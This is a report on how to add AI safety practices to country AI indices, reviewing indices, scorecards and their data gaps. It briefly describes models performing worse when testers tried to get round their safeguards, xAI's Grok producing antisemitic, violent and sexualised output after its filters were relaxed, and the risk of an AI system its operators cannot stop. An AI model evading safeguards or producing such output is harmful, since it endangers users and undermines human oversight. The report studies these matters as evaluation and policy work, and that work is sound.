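# Adding AI safety practices to country indices: what data exists and how to handle what is missing

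## What AI indices measure and what counts as a safety practice

Universities, think tanks and international bodies publish indices that compare countries on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these indices cover investment, research, skilled workers, computing power and government policy. They contain much less on AI safety practices, which are the steps developers and governments take to prevent or limit harm from AI, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents. Adding these practices to an index is harder than finding a few more columns of data, partly because of how indices work and partly because of where the practices happen.

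### How a composite index works

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score, usually to rank countries. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines health, education and income. An indicator is one measured quantity, such as the number of AI laws a country has passed. Related indicators form a pillar, which has its own score that counts toward the total.

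Indicators come in units that do not add up (dollars, papers, percentages), so compilers start by rescaling them. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, set out a common method, which they use for Stanford University's index. They take a country's value, subtract the lowest value in the sample, and divide by the gap between the highest and the lowest:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{value} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}} \times 100$$

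The top country gets 100 and the bottom one gets 0. A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the total is the weighted average of the pillars.

Here is a toy version with three countries, three indicators and two pillars. Each arrow leads from the raw value to the rescaled one.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, $ billion | 50 → 100 | 10 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
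| AI share of job postings | 1% → 0 | 3% → 100 | 2% → 50 |
| Economy pillar (investment weighs 3, postings 1) | 75 | 40 | 12.5 |
| AI safety rules in force | 2 → 0 | 4 → 50 | 6 → 100 |
| Safety pillar | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Total if economy weighs 3 and safety 1 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 34.4 |
| Total if the pillars weigh the same | 37.5 | 45 | 56.3 |

Changing the pillar weights reverses the ranking. Country A scores 0 on safety even though it has two safety rules, because 0 means "lowest in the sample". If a fourth country with twelve rules were added, Country C's safety score would drop from 100 to 40 even though its own rules had not changed.

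The three-to-one weighting is plausible. At Stanford, four senior team members each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. They thought responsible AI was relatively important, but gave its pillar a lower weight because the data covered some countries better than others. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that a new safety indicator with sparse data may have little effect on the ranking, even if its compilers consider it important.

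### The main country indices

Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* reviews nine AI indices for the Portulans Institute, a research organisation, and sorts most of them into those about developing and adopting AI and those about governing it. Safety is a small part of the first group and a larger but rather vaguely defined part of the second.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries by how much AI activity they have. The 2024 version has 42 indicators in eight pillars. All six indicators in its Responsible AI pillar are counts of papers submitted to academic conferences. The Stanford team writes that these counts are not meant to represent a country's responsible AI fully, and that it included the pillar partly to encourage researchers to develop better measures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended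 the data through 2024 and trimmed the indicator set, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists a further update for the end of 2026.

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers more countries than the other four indices described here. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) score 195 countries on 69 indicators to assess how far each government can "harness AI to benefit the public". One of the six pillars, Resilience, includes whether a government monitors and prepares for new risks to national safety and security. It also covers the social, economic and environmental strains of adopting AI, so the pillar's score does not measure safety alone.

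The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is interested in adoption. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* measures how ready 174 countries are to take up AI, using simple averages of such things as broadband subscriptions, science graduates, tariffs and even the reliability of the post. It has no indicator of AI safety practice. The nearest thing is the number of secure internet servers per million people. (The IMF also advises against using the index for rankings, since several of its indicators rest on people's perceptions.)

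The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, Financial Nigeria reported. The index aims to measure how far 135 countries protect human rights as AI spreads. One local expert per country gathered evidence on five dimensions, including Trust and Safety, according to *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) in the trade magazine African Wireless Communications.

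Only one of the five, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), is entirely about safety. The index, introduced by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, assesses how prepared 40 countries are for AI's safety problems. Its six pillars cover the national environment (cybersecurity and incidents), safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, research, international participation, and planning for existential risk (the risk that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival).

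The two governance indices rank countries very differently. Norway is first of 135 countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI but 28th of 40 in the Beijing index, while China is third in the Beijing index and outside the top fifteen in the Global Index. The two used evidence from different dates, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Beijing index gives credit for having a safety institute, publishing safety papers, holding patents and attending summits, and Norway took part in only one of the ten international initiatives it counted. The Global Index gives credit for protecting workers, children and users of public services. An index's title is a poor guide to what it measures, so anyone who wants safety data from an existing index has to check its indicators.

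### Safety practices of developers and governments

A safety practice is something that a developer or a government does, so a research paper on AI safety is at best a proxy for practices that are harder to measure. A country may produce hundreds of such papers while its companies do very little safety testing, and the reverse is also possible.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most detailed list of safety practices for developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its index grades companies, mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It uses 37 indicators and a panel of seven outside experts, including Zeng. Four kinds of practice that are on its list or closely related to it are the natural candidates for a country index.

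- **Testing before release.** The developer checks whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack. It may also run an uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much the model increases people's ability to cause harm, or let independent experts test the model before the public gets it.
- **Safeguards.** These limit what users can do with a model. One example is protection against fine-tuning, or further training, that would strip out the model's safety behaviour.
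- **Security.** The main concern is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The institute does not grade spending on this, because companies rarely disclose it.
- **Incident reporting.** The developer tells governments, and ideally other companies, when something has gone seriously wrong.

Testing and safeguards should be assessed together because test results can lead developers to add safeguards. In 2025, three leading developers put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A company that skipped the tests would not have had this reason to add safeguards, and its models would have seemed less risky to outsiders.

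The institute's list also includes items that aren't safety practices. Companies get credit for endorsing a public statement against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and for answering the institute's own survey. Both may indicate a company's attitude, but a country index that uses the overall grade will include them too.

Governments can set up bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, that test or study advanced AI. They can pass binding rules for developers and for companies that use AI. They can also oversee their own use of AI, for instance in welfare, policing or migration, where a faulty system may cause someone to lose a benefit or their liberty.

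Each of these needs a precise definition. The Beijing index lists nine countries with a national safety institution as of February 2025. Argentina's entry is an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security" that the government announced among new tools against cybercrime, which sounds more like police using AI than anyone testing it. Zeng's team found safety-related laws or frameworks in 17 of the 40 countries, but most of the laws were mainly about cybersecurity and information security. Only 18% of the countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI require public bodies to disclose their own AI systems.

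### Commitment, implementation and outcome

An indicator of AI safety practice can measure commitment, implementation or outcome. For example, a company makes a commitment when it signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It implements that commitment when it tests its next model for dangerous capabilities and acts on the results. The outcome is whether the released model resists misuse and whether fewer people are harmed. Compilers make a mistake when they collect data on one of these and describe it as another.

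Commitments are the easiest to collect because companies and governments like to announce them, but they can become outdated. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. An index that recorded those pledges once and never updated them would still give credit for them. The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", so it looks at the tests companies have carried out when it grades them on Risk Assessment.

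The same gap exists for governments. Puerta Pereira criticised the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI for measuring stated policies. In the second edition, the researchers recorded separately whether a framework (a law or policy) existed and whether there was evidence that the government was implementing it, such as a budget, a working oversight body or a monitoring system. They found such evidence in only 55% of the cases with an active framework, and in 45% of those in the Global South.

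It would be convenient if a compiler could simply mark every law down by half. But the gap varies too much by subject. In Africa, African Wireless Communications reports, governments have implemented about 20% of frameworks on ethics and sustainability and about 66% of those on labour and skills. So a count of laws carries little information about practice unless someone checks subject by subject. (Some of the missing evidence may also exist without the local expert having found it, so 55% could be somewhat low.)

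Most people ultimately care about outcomes, but these are the hardest to attribute to a country. The Future of Life Institute uses safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and documented incidents, and concedes that these probably understate real harm. A country index has the further problem that a model can cause harm outside the country where it was developed. If a model from a Californian company gives dangerous advice to a teenager in Nairobi, it is not obvious whether the United States, Kenya or both should lose points.

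### A few developers and many countries

The most consequential safety practices, those at the frontier, belong to a handful of companies, so a country index that includes them will lack data for most countries whatever formula it uses. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI in the United States, Google DeepMind in Britain (though its parent is American), Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. These represent four countries at most. If those grades were added to an index the size of Oxford Insights', at least 191 of the 195 countries would have no grade.

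Zeng's team had the same problem on a smaller scale. They measured the industry side of existential-risk planning with the institute's 2024 grades, which covered six companies in the United States, Britain and China. The other 37 countries had no company to grade.

Peru's cell is empty because the country has no frontier developer. A score of zero would penalise it for the practices of a company that does not exist, and a high score would reward it for them. Imputation, which means filling a missing value with an estimate, would in effect score Peru as if it had a developer of average caution.

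The few filled cells are also hard to turn into national scores. France ranks second in the Government AI Readiness Index and fourth in the Global Index on Responsible AI, yet Mistral, the only French company among the nine graded, came last. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The United States has both the company with the best grade, Anthropic, and one of the three that failed, xAI, so an average of the American companies' grades would describe none of them well.

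Oxford Insights' chief executive distinguishes "model makers", the few nations able to build cutting-edge AI, from "model takers", which manage its effects. For a model taker, safety practice mostly means what the government does about systems built elsewhere: whether it can test them, what rules it enforces, and how it monitors its own agencies. An index compiler can look for these practices in any country. But they differ from what a laboratory does before releasing a model, and a score that combines the two is hard to interpret.

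Evidence is patchy even for the companies that make the models. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* describes data on how companies build and deploy AI as scattered, hidden in proprietary processes or never collected. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while results on responsible AI remain sparse. Index compilers who insist on broad coverage, as Stanford's do, therefore tend to use things they can count in nearly every country, such as strategies, laws and papers. These are mostly commitments and proxies, and they can be poor evidence of whether anyone is testing models.

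## Choosing an indicator and testing whether data can support it

A compiler who wants a better indicator than a count of strategies or papers needs a way to check candidates before adopting one. Fattorini and colleagues list five criteria they use to check data for Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, and name indicators they wanted but had to leave out.

### Stanford's criteria and the indicators that failed them

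An indicator is relevant if its data bears directly on something the index sets out to measure, and significant if it makes a real difference to that thing. Accuracy requires a reputable provider, or careful validation if the compilers collect the data themselves. Coverage means data for many countries and years. Traceability means the data is easy to follow and updated every year.

A compiler can judge an indicator's relevance and significance without outside data, but its accuracy, coverage and traceability depend on what other people have recorded. Stanford's rejected indicators failed on these data-dependent criteria. The team considered the share of businesses that use AI, but the available surveys covered too few countries. It wanted opinion surveys, but pollsters did not always repeat them every year and the questions changed over time. It also asked national statistical offices for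 graduate numbers, but some offices never replied, and the data for some countries was incomplete or not detailed enough.

The replacements are weaker. In the 2024 edition, the Public Opinion pillar uses social media data, such as how much people post about AI and how positive the posts are. The Education pillar counts AI study programmes taught in English, which probably favours English-speaking countries, and Britain has the most.

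When the criteria conflict, the team prioritizes coverage. This makes sense for a tool that compares countries on AI activity in general, but the same rule applied to safety would exclude nearly everything that frontier developers do.

### The Responsible AI pillar

Each of the six indicators in the 2024 pillar counts submissions on responsible AI topics to one conference. Four of the conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) cover AI and machine learning in general, while FAccT and AIES specialise in ethics and social effects. Fattorini and colleagues note that these counts miss, for example, how far businesses put responsible AI into practice. They kept the pillar to underline the subject's importance and in the hope of prompting better measures. Both are good reasons to have such a pillar, but they don't make its scores more accurate.

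The tool rescales each indicator separately, so the leading country at each conference scores 100, whether it submitted twenty papers or five hundred. Unless the weights correct for this, a few papers at a small conference can add as much to a country's score as hundreds at a large one.

The pillar's current contents are less clear. Fattorini and colleagues mention "refined indicator coverage" in their announcement of the 2025 edition but leave the details to separate release notes. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the team cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into a Talent pillar, leaving seven pillars. Both this article and Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* still list Responsible AI as a pillar, but neither names its indicators. The team has probably merged or dropped some of the six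 conference counts, which would otherwise make up about a quarter of the 23 indicators. The announcement mentions no new measure of conduct.

According to AI Spectrum India, the 23 indicators that were kept are "highly comparable" across countries. If comparability is now the standard for inclusion, a safety indicator with patchy data will be harder to add.

### What a paper count can show

A count of accepted papers shows how much research attention a subject gets. It also gives some idea of how many people in a country understand the subject well enough to staff a safety institute or check a company's tests. An index could reasonably use the count as an indicator of research capacity, provided it labels the indicator that way.

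The number of responsible AI papers a country publishes is a poor guide to how its companies behave. Stanford HAI counted the papers accepted at the same six conferences in 2024 and 2025. The United States fell from 788 to 394, half as many, while China rose from 322 to 812. If an index used these totals as its only responsible AI indicator, with scores running from 0 for no papers to 100 for the highest count, the American score would fall from 100 to 49 in a year and the Chinese score would rise from 41 to 100. American companies are unlikely to have become half as careful in that time. Stanford HAI describes the reversal as consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall, which suggests that the count partly measures the volume of AI research.

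Only 641 of the 1,521 papers accepted in 2025 (42%) dealt with security and safety. Many of the others were about fairness, privacy or transparency, which are important but different subjects. A paper also counts for its authors' country, whatever it is about. If researchers in Singapore find a dangerous flaw in an American model, the paper counts for Singapore, even if the American company never fixes the flaw.

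Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey have produced a rough version of the measure that the Stanford team said it lacked. Their survey scores businesses on how far they have put responsible AI into practice, from 1 (foundational practices developed) to 4 (comprehensive practices fully operational). The global average was 2.3 in 2025, up from 2.0 a year earlier. These scores reflect what companies do much more closely than a count of papers does, although the companies assessed themselves and most presumably use AI rather than build it. However, the published scores are for four regions, all between 2.2 and 2.5, and the survey has no responses from China. Its coverage is therefore inadequate, like that of the business adoption surveys.

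### Six candidates against the five criteria

The table applies Stanford's criteria to six possible safety indicators for an index that aims to cover most of the world. "Partly" means the indicator meets the criterion for some countries or under some definitions.

| Candidate | Relevance | Significance | Accuracy | Coverage | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Partly: a commitment | Partly: companies can weaken them | Passes: the text is public | Fails: few developers | Partly: revised at any time |
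| Testing before release | Passes | Passes | Fails: results rarely comparable | Fails: few developers | Fails: no common yearly source |
| Incident counts | Partly: an outcome | Passes | Fails: depends on who reports | Partly: some regions barely visible | Partly: past totals change |
| Existence of an AI safety institute | Passes | Partly: powers differ | Partly: no agreed definition | Passes | Passes |
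| Binding safety law | Passes | Partly: enforcement differs | Partly: "safety" is vague | Passes | Passes |
| Independent audits | Passes | Passes | Fails: no common standard | Fails: very few to count | Fails: no common yearly source |

Testing and audits would be the best indicators of whether developers are careful, but the data on them is the worst. The best data covers institutes and laws, which only show that a government has set something up.

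Safety frameworks are documents in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They are public and so easy to count, but a plain count favours countries with many developers. A compiler could instead use the share of a country's frontier developers that have a framework. However, France has only one company among the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded, so its score would be either 0 or 100.

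Incident counts fail because a high count may mean more accidents or just more journalists looking for them. Stanford HAI also warns that its preferred database leans towards English-language media.

Even a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether a country has an AI safety institute, depends on the definition used. Stanford HAI lists five countries with fully operational institutes (Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel) and two that have launched theirs (India and France), which makes seven. Adding the four it lists as in development (Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil) makes eleven, and adding Kenya and Australia, which belong to the international network but have no formal institute, makes thirteen. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counted nine. An index has to publish its definition, or readers cannot tell whether a change in the number is real or comes from a change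 in definition. The institutes also have different goals. The British and Israeli bodies emphasise security, while the European Union's AI Office can also enforce the law.

Laws are easier to find in large numbers. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) identified 376 frameworks and 828 government initiatives, so a determined team can collect this kind of evidence across more than a hundred countries. Deciding which of them concern safety is harder. The index's methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), divides 38 indicators among five dimensions, only one of which is Trust and Safety. Stanford's tool has the same problem. Its 2024 edition counts 23 AI-related laws in the United States since 2017, but a law can be AI-related without making any system safer. Anyone compiling an index also has to decide whether to count an EU law once or for every member state. Counting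 it for every member seems right, since it binds companies in all of them, but it makes 27 countries look more active than their own parliaments have been.

Independent audits need an auditor with access to the system and a standard to audit against. At present, the most likely standard may be ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 36% of organisations cited it as an influence on their responsible AI decisions, but that doesn't mean they had passed an audit against it. Even a certificate would be evidence of how a company is run, and might reveal little about whether a particular model can help someone attack a power grid.

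### Why the data is missing

Some of the gaps come from secrecy. Developers have commercial reasons to hide how they build models, and security reasons to withhold some test results, since details of how testers broke a safeguard could help attackers. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data and the resources used to build models. Index builders should be careful about penalising all secrecy equally. For instance, they could ask whether an outside body has seen the test results, a question a company can usually answer without publishing the results.

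Even when companies disclose results, they often measure different things. Of the seven leading models that Stanford HAI compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of the safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Stanford HAI notes that this does not necessarily mean the companies are ignoring the subject, because they do run internal tests but rarely report the results on a common set of benchmarks.

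A yes-or-no indicator for "tests before release" would hide how thorough the tests were. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under normal use, but every model tested did worse when the testers tried to get round its safeguards. A company that tested only normal use could truthfully answer yes. A usable definition would have to specify which dangers the company tested for and how hard the testers tried, and ideally whether the testing was finished before the release.

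Even with perfect disclosure, national scores can be unstable because there are so few developers. An index normally gets some stability from averaging over many firms or people, but in a country with a single frontier developer, one decision by that company can move the national score from bottom to top.

Practices can also change much faster than an annual index is updated. In July 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok relaxed its safety filters. Grok then produced antisemitic and violent posts, and xAI removed them and temporarily suspended Grok's text responses. An annual indicator might record the filters as they were before, during or after this episode, depending on when the data was collected.

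Publication adds a further delay. Stanford released the 2025 edition of its tool in November 2025 with data through 2024, so the newest figures were almost eleven months old. The *AI Index Report 2026* used data from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which researchers had collected between November 2023 and February 2024. A two-year delay would hardly matter for data on broadband or graduates, but it matters for AI safeguards because several generations of models come out in that time.

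Fattorini and colleagues plan to average over three or five years so that a single odd year doesn't distort a country's rank. That would help with the paper counts but would probably do harm for safety practices, since a company that dropped a safeguard last year would keep most of the credit for it. Dating each observation and setting a rule for when it expires would be more useful.

### Measuring resilience instead

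For countries that have no AI developers, one option is to measure how well society could withstand harm from advanced AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for this. It is based on the observation that risk depends on where people use a model as well as on what the model can do. A model that helps with hacking is more dangerous in a country where hospitals run old, unpatched software.

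The framework has three categories, adapted from research on disasters. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Coping capacity means the resources for responding in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce risk over the longer term. Gandhi and colleagues work through two dangers, with examples such as these:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
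|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, supply of security specialists | Emergency plans, medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Security standards, training of future specialists | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Measuring defences suits a country index because every country has hospitals and computer networks, so Peru would get a score based on something that exists there. Gandhi and colleagues draw on an argument from earlier work that restricting models will become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers release powerful systems without safeguards. If that is right, a country's defences will matter more over time, whoever builds the models. Developers could also use the results, for example by making a model refuse more cyber requests where defences are weak.

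Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data, and did not attempt an overall score. The main difficulty was finding a baseline. Without a definition of adequate resilience or scores for other countries, they could not easily tell whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were themselves index rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. An index built from such sources would combine existing composites, and could count the same hospital beds twice. The Global Health Security Index was useful because its compilers publish the sub-indicators. The team found no cybersecurity index with usable sub-indicators, and up-to-date information was often hard to get.

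Still, the trial produced more specific advice than a national ranking usually gives a government. Australia might benefit from larger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used for chemical or biological weapons, and better adherence to security practices across government.

The framework does well on Stanford's criterion of coverage, especially for general conditions such as national income. Its significance is harder to establish. Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators "indicative only" and say that better ones will require evidence of how AI harms arise in practice. They also admit that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap. Several of the proposed measures, including income per person and tax revenue as a share of the economy, would favor rich, well-run countries. The IMF's preparedness index already does something similar.

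The more basic objection is that resilience is a poor measure of how carefully developers build AI. A country with excellent hospitals and a reckless developer would score well, even though the developer's model could cause damage in any country. Resilience measures how well a country can cope with harm, rather than what its developers do to prevent it, so it makes more sense as a separate pillar than as a substitute for missing data on testing.

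The framework also leaves out loss of human control over an advanced AI system, a danger that some developers' safety frameworks address. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for it but decided that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were still too underdeveloped. Nobody has yet agreed on a measure, comparable to a count of hospital beds, that would show whether Australia could cope with an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

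## Collecting evidence on what developers do

To assess how carefully frontier developers work, an index compiler can read what they publish, reuse an existing scorecard, send them questions, or look at how their models perform in tests run by outsiders. Reading what developers publish costs the least, but it depends on what they choose to disclose. Outside tests take the most money and skill, but a developer can't prevent them by withholding information, at least once its model is on sale.

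### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. The cards are long and every company writes them differently, so a compiler has to turn them into comparable entries. The Future of Life Institute has already done much of this work. An appendix to its 2026 AI Safety Index sets out, side by side, what nine companies disclosed about their leading models. On biological and chemical weapons, the entries come down to this:

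| Company and model | Tests described | Company's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Probing by 11 experts; virology tasks; evading DNA screening | Needs strong safeguards; not capable enough to help create novel weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Question sets, some with PhD scientists as a baseline; outside testers | "High" capability, below "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Question sets; attack scenarios designed by experts; outside testers | Below its alert threshold |
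| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge; laboratory troubleshooting; multi-step tasks | "High risk" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Question sets on laboratory work and chemistry | No risk level given |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Tested, but no details | None given |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned | None given |

Turning the last column into a score would be a mistake. Each company sets its own thresholds, so OpenAI's "High" and Meta's "moderate" aren't on the same scale. A weak model will also get a low risk level even if its developer is careless.

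Questions about procedure work better, such as whether the company released the same version of the model that it tested. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai did, according to the institute's notes. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests but described the changes. It is also useful to ask whether outsiders took part and whether the company tested a version with its refusals removed, which gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone broke the safeguards.

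Even simple questions need a rule about which model counts. The institute concludes that no company ran a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on whether a model helps people cause harm) on the flagship models it assessed. Yet its notes on Google DeepMind list preliminary results from an uplift trial by an outside laboratory. The discrepancy probably arises because the trial appears in Google's report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. A compiler could reasonably count or exclude that trial, but should apply the same rule to every company.

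Safety frameworks are shorter and easier to code. Five of the nine companies have published one, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, so having one will soon be a weaker sign of voluntary care. The frameworks' contents vary a good deal. The institute's reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI's framework doesn't specify who has the authority to decide.

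An index can turn most of these complaints into yes-or-no questions. Does the framework contain at least one measurable threshold? Does it name who can stop a release, and can anyone overrule that person? Does an outside body check compliance? Two people reading the same framework should mostly agree on the answers, which is less likely with a grade out of ten.

It would be worth little to record the answers once, however, because companies revise these documents.

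Several developers now allow themselves to relax their safeguards if competitors don't have similar ones. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments have built a durable alternative. Because these policies can change, each answer needs a date and a link to the version of the policy it came from.

### The AI Safety Index

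The institute's index is the most thorough scorecard built on such documents. It comes out twice a year, and the fourth and latest edition appeared in July 2026. Staff chose companies by their models' position on a public leaderboard in April and by continued investment in frontier systems, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though it had no top-ten model then.

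Staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
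|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
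| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The numeric scores are safer to use than the letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the Future of Life Institute reports its letter grade inconsistently. The grade is a C+ in the results text but a C in the grade table and the institute's two-page summary.

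For a compiler who cares mainly about testing, the Risk Assessment grade is more useful than the overall one, because it covers assessments that companies have carried out and leaves out promises. But the experts used no fixed weights and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can drop an unwanted indicator and recalculate a domain grade, or see how far the experts disagreed. A compiler who wants to choose the indicators would need to score the evidence in the appendix afresh.

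Grade changes between editions also need careful interpretation. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower overall grades than in December 2025, and Meta got a higher one. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Some of the change is clearly about conduct, since reviewers marked xAI down over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors. It is hard to tell how much of the rest comes from the new indicators.

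Chinese regulators require security assessments before release, whereas American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, so the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese law to help them compare the two. It still concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected their regulatory environment. An index that also has an indicator for national AI law could therefore count the same rules twice.

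### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a narrower scorecard that measures only disclosure. It scores each developer out of 100 for what it reveals about how it built its model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Taken at face value, these averages mean that companies disclosed more in 2024 and then less in 2025.

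Some of the rise came from a change of method. For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information. In 2024 they asked the developers to submit reports, and this request increased transparency by leading companies to disclose things they had not published before.

The fall has several causes, and the largest is that the set of companies changed. Only nine of the 14 developers scored in 2024 were among the 13 scored in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the developers that left included the BigCode project, the top scorer of 2024 with 85. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell from 55 to 49, so holding the set of companies constant removes about two thirds of the drop.

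The remaining six points reflect both developers' conduct and new criteria, because the 2025 edition added indicators on how developers acquire data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them. Conduct appears to have changed in both directions, since Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 under the same new criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the overall fall as a deterioration, which seems right for most of the nine companies but exaggerated as a description of the full 18-point drop.

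These scores may not measure safety. IBM, which isn't a frontier developer, has the highest score, while five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle, from 31 to 46. The 2025 edition suggests that big companies want to avoid embarrassingly low rankings but have little reason to aim for high ones. It also found that developers tend to disclose the results of risk evaluations but say much less about the methods, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

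The transparency scores and the Future of Life Institute's grades rank the eight companies they both cover in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. Companies that disclose more may also be more careful, but the institute's experts could give credit only for practices they had evidence of. Some of the agreement therefore probably comes from disclosure itself, and an index that used both sources would partly count disclosure twice.

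### Scoring companies against their promises

Another approach is to score companies against standards they have accepted. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns eight commitments that AI companies made to the American government in 2023 into a detailed rubric, and scores 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%.

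Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero means that a company had not shown publicly what it does. These 11 companies probably do something to protect their weights, which are some of their most valuable property, and there are decent security reasons for keeping some of the details private. The Future of Life Institute faced the same lack of public information and decided not to grade spending on weight security.

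Both choices are defensible. A zero is a fair score for whether a company has shown that it kept its promise, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the weights are safe, so the data can't support using it in a country index under the heading "security".

Commitment scorecards also don't cover companies that never signed. Signing on its own is weak evidence. The institute's experts gave the four companies without a safety framework a little credit for signing relevant commitments, which one expert called "generic and used only as a reference".

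### Which benchmarks developers report

Developers of leading models have reported few safety benchmark results, although benchmarks should be easier to compare because every developer can run the same questions. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models on nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of safety and responsible AI. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 for safety and responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral Large 3.

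An empty cell may reflect unreported internal tests or an outdated benchmark rather than neglect. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, is on Stanford's safety list, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges Anthropic used from it, and Anthropic has said that the latest models have nearly exhausted tests of this type. A developer that replaces an easy test with a harder one would lose a tick in the table.

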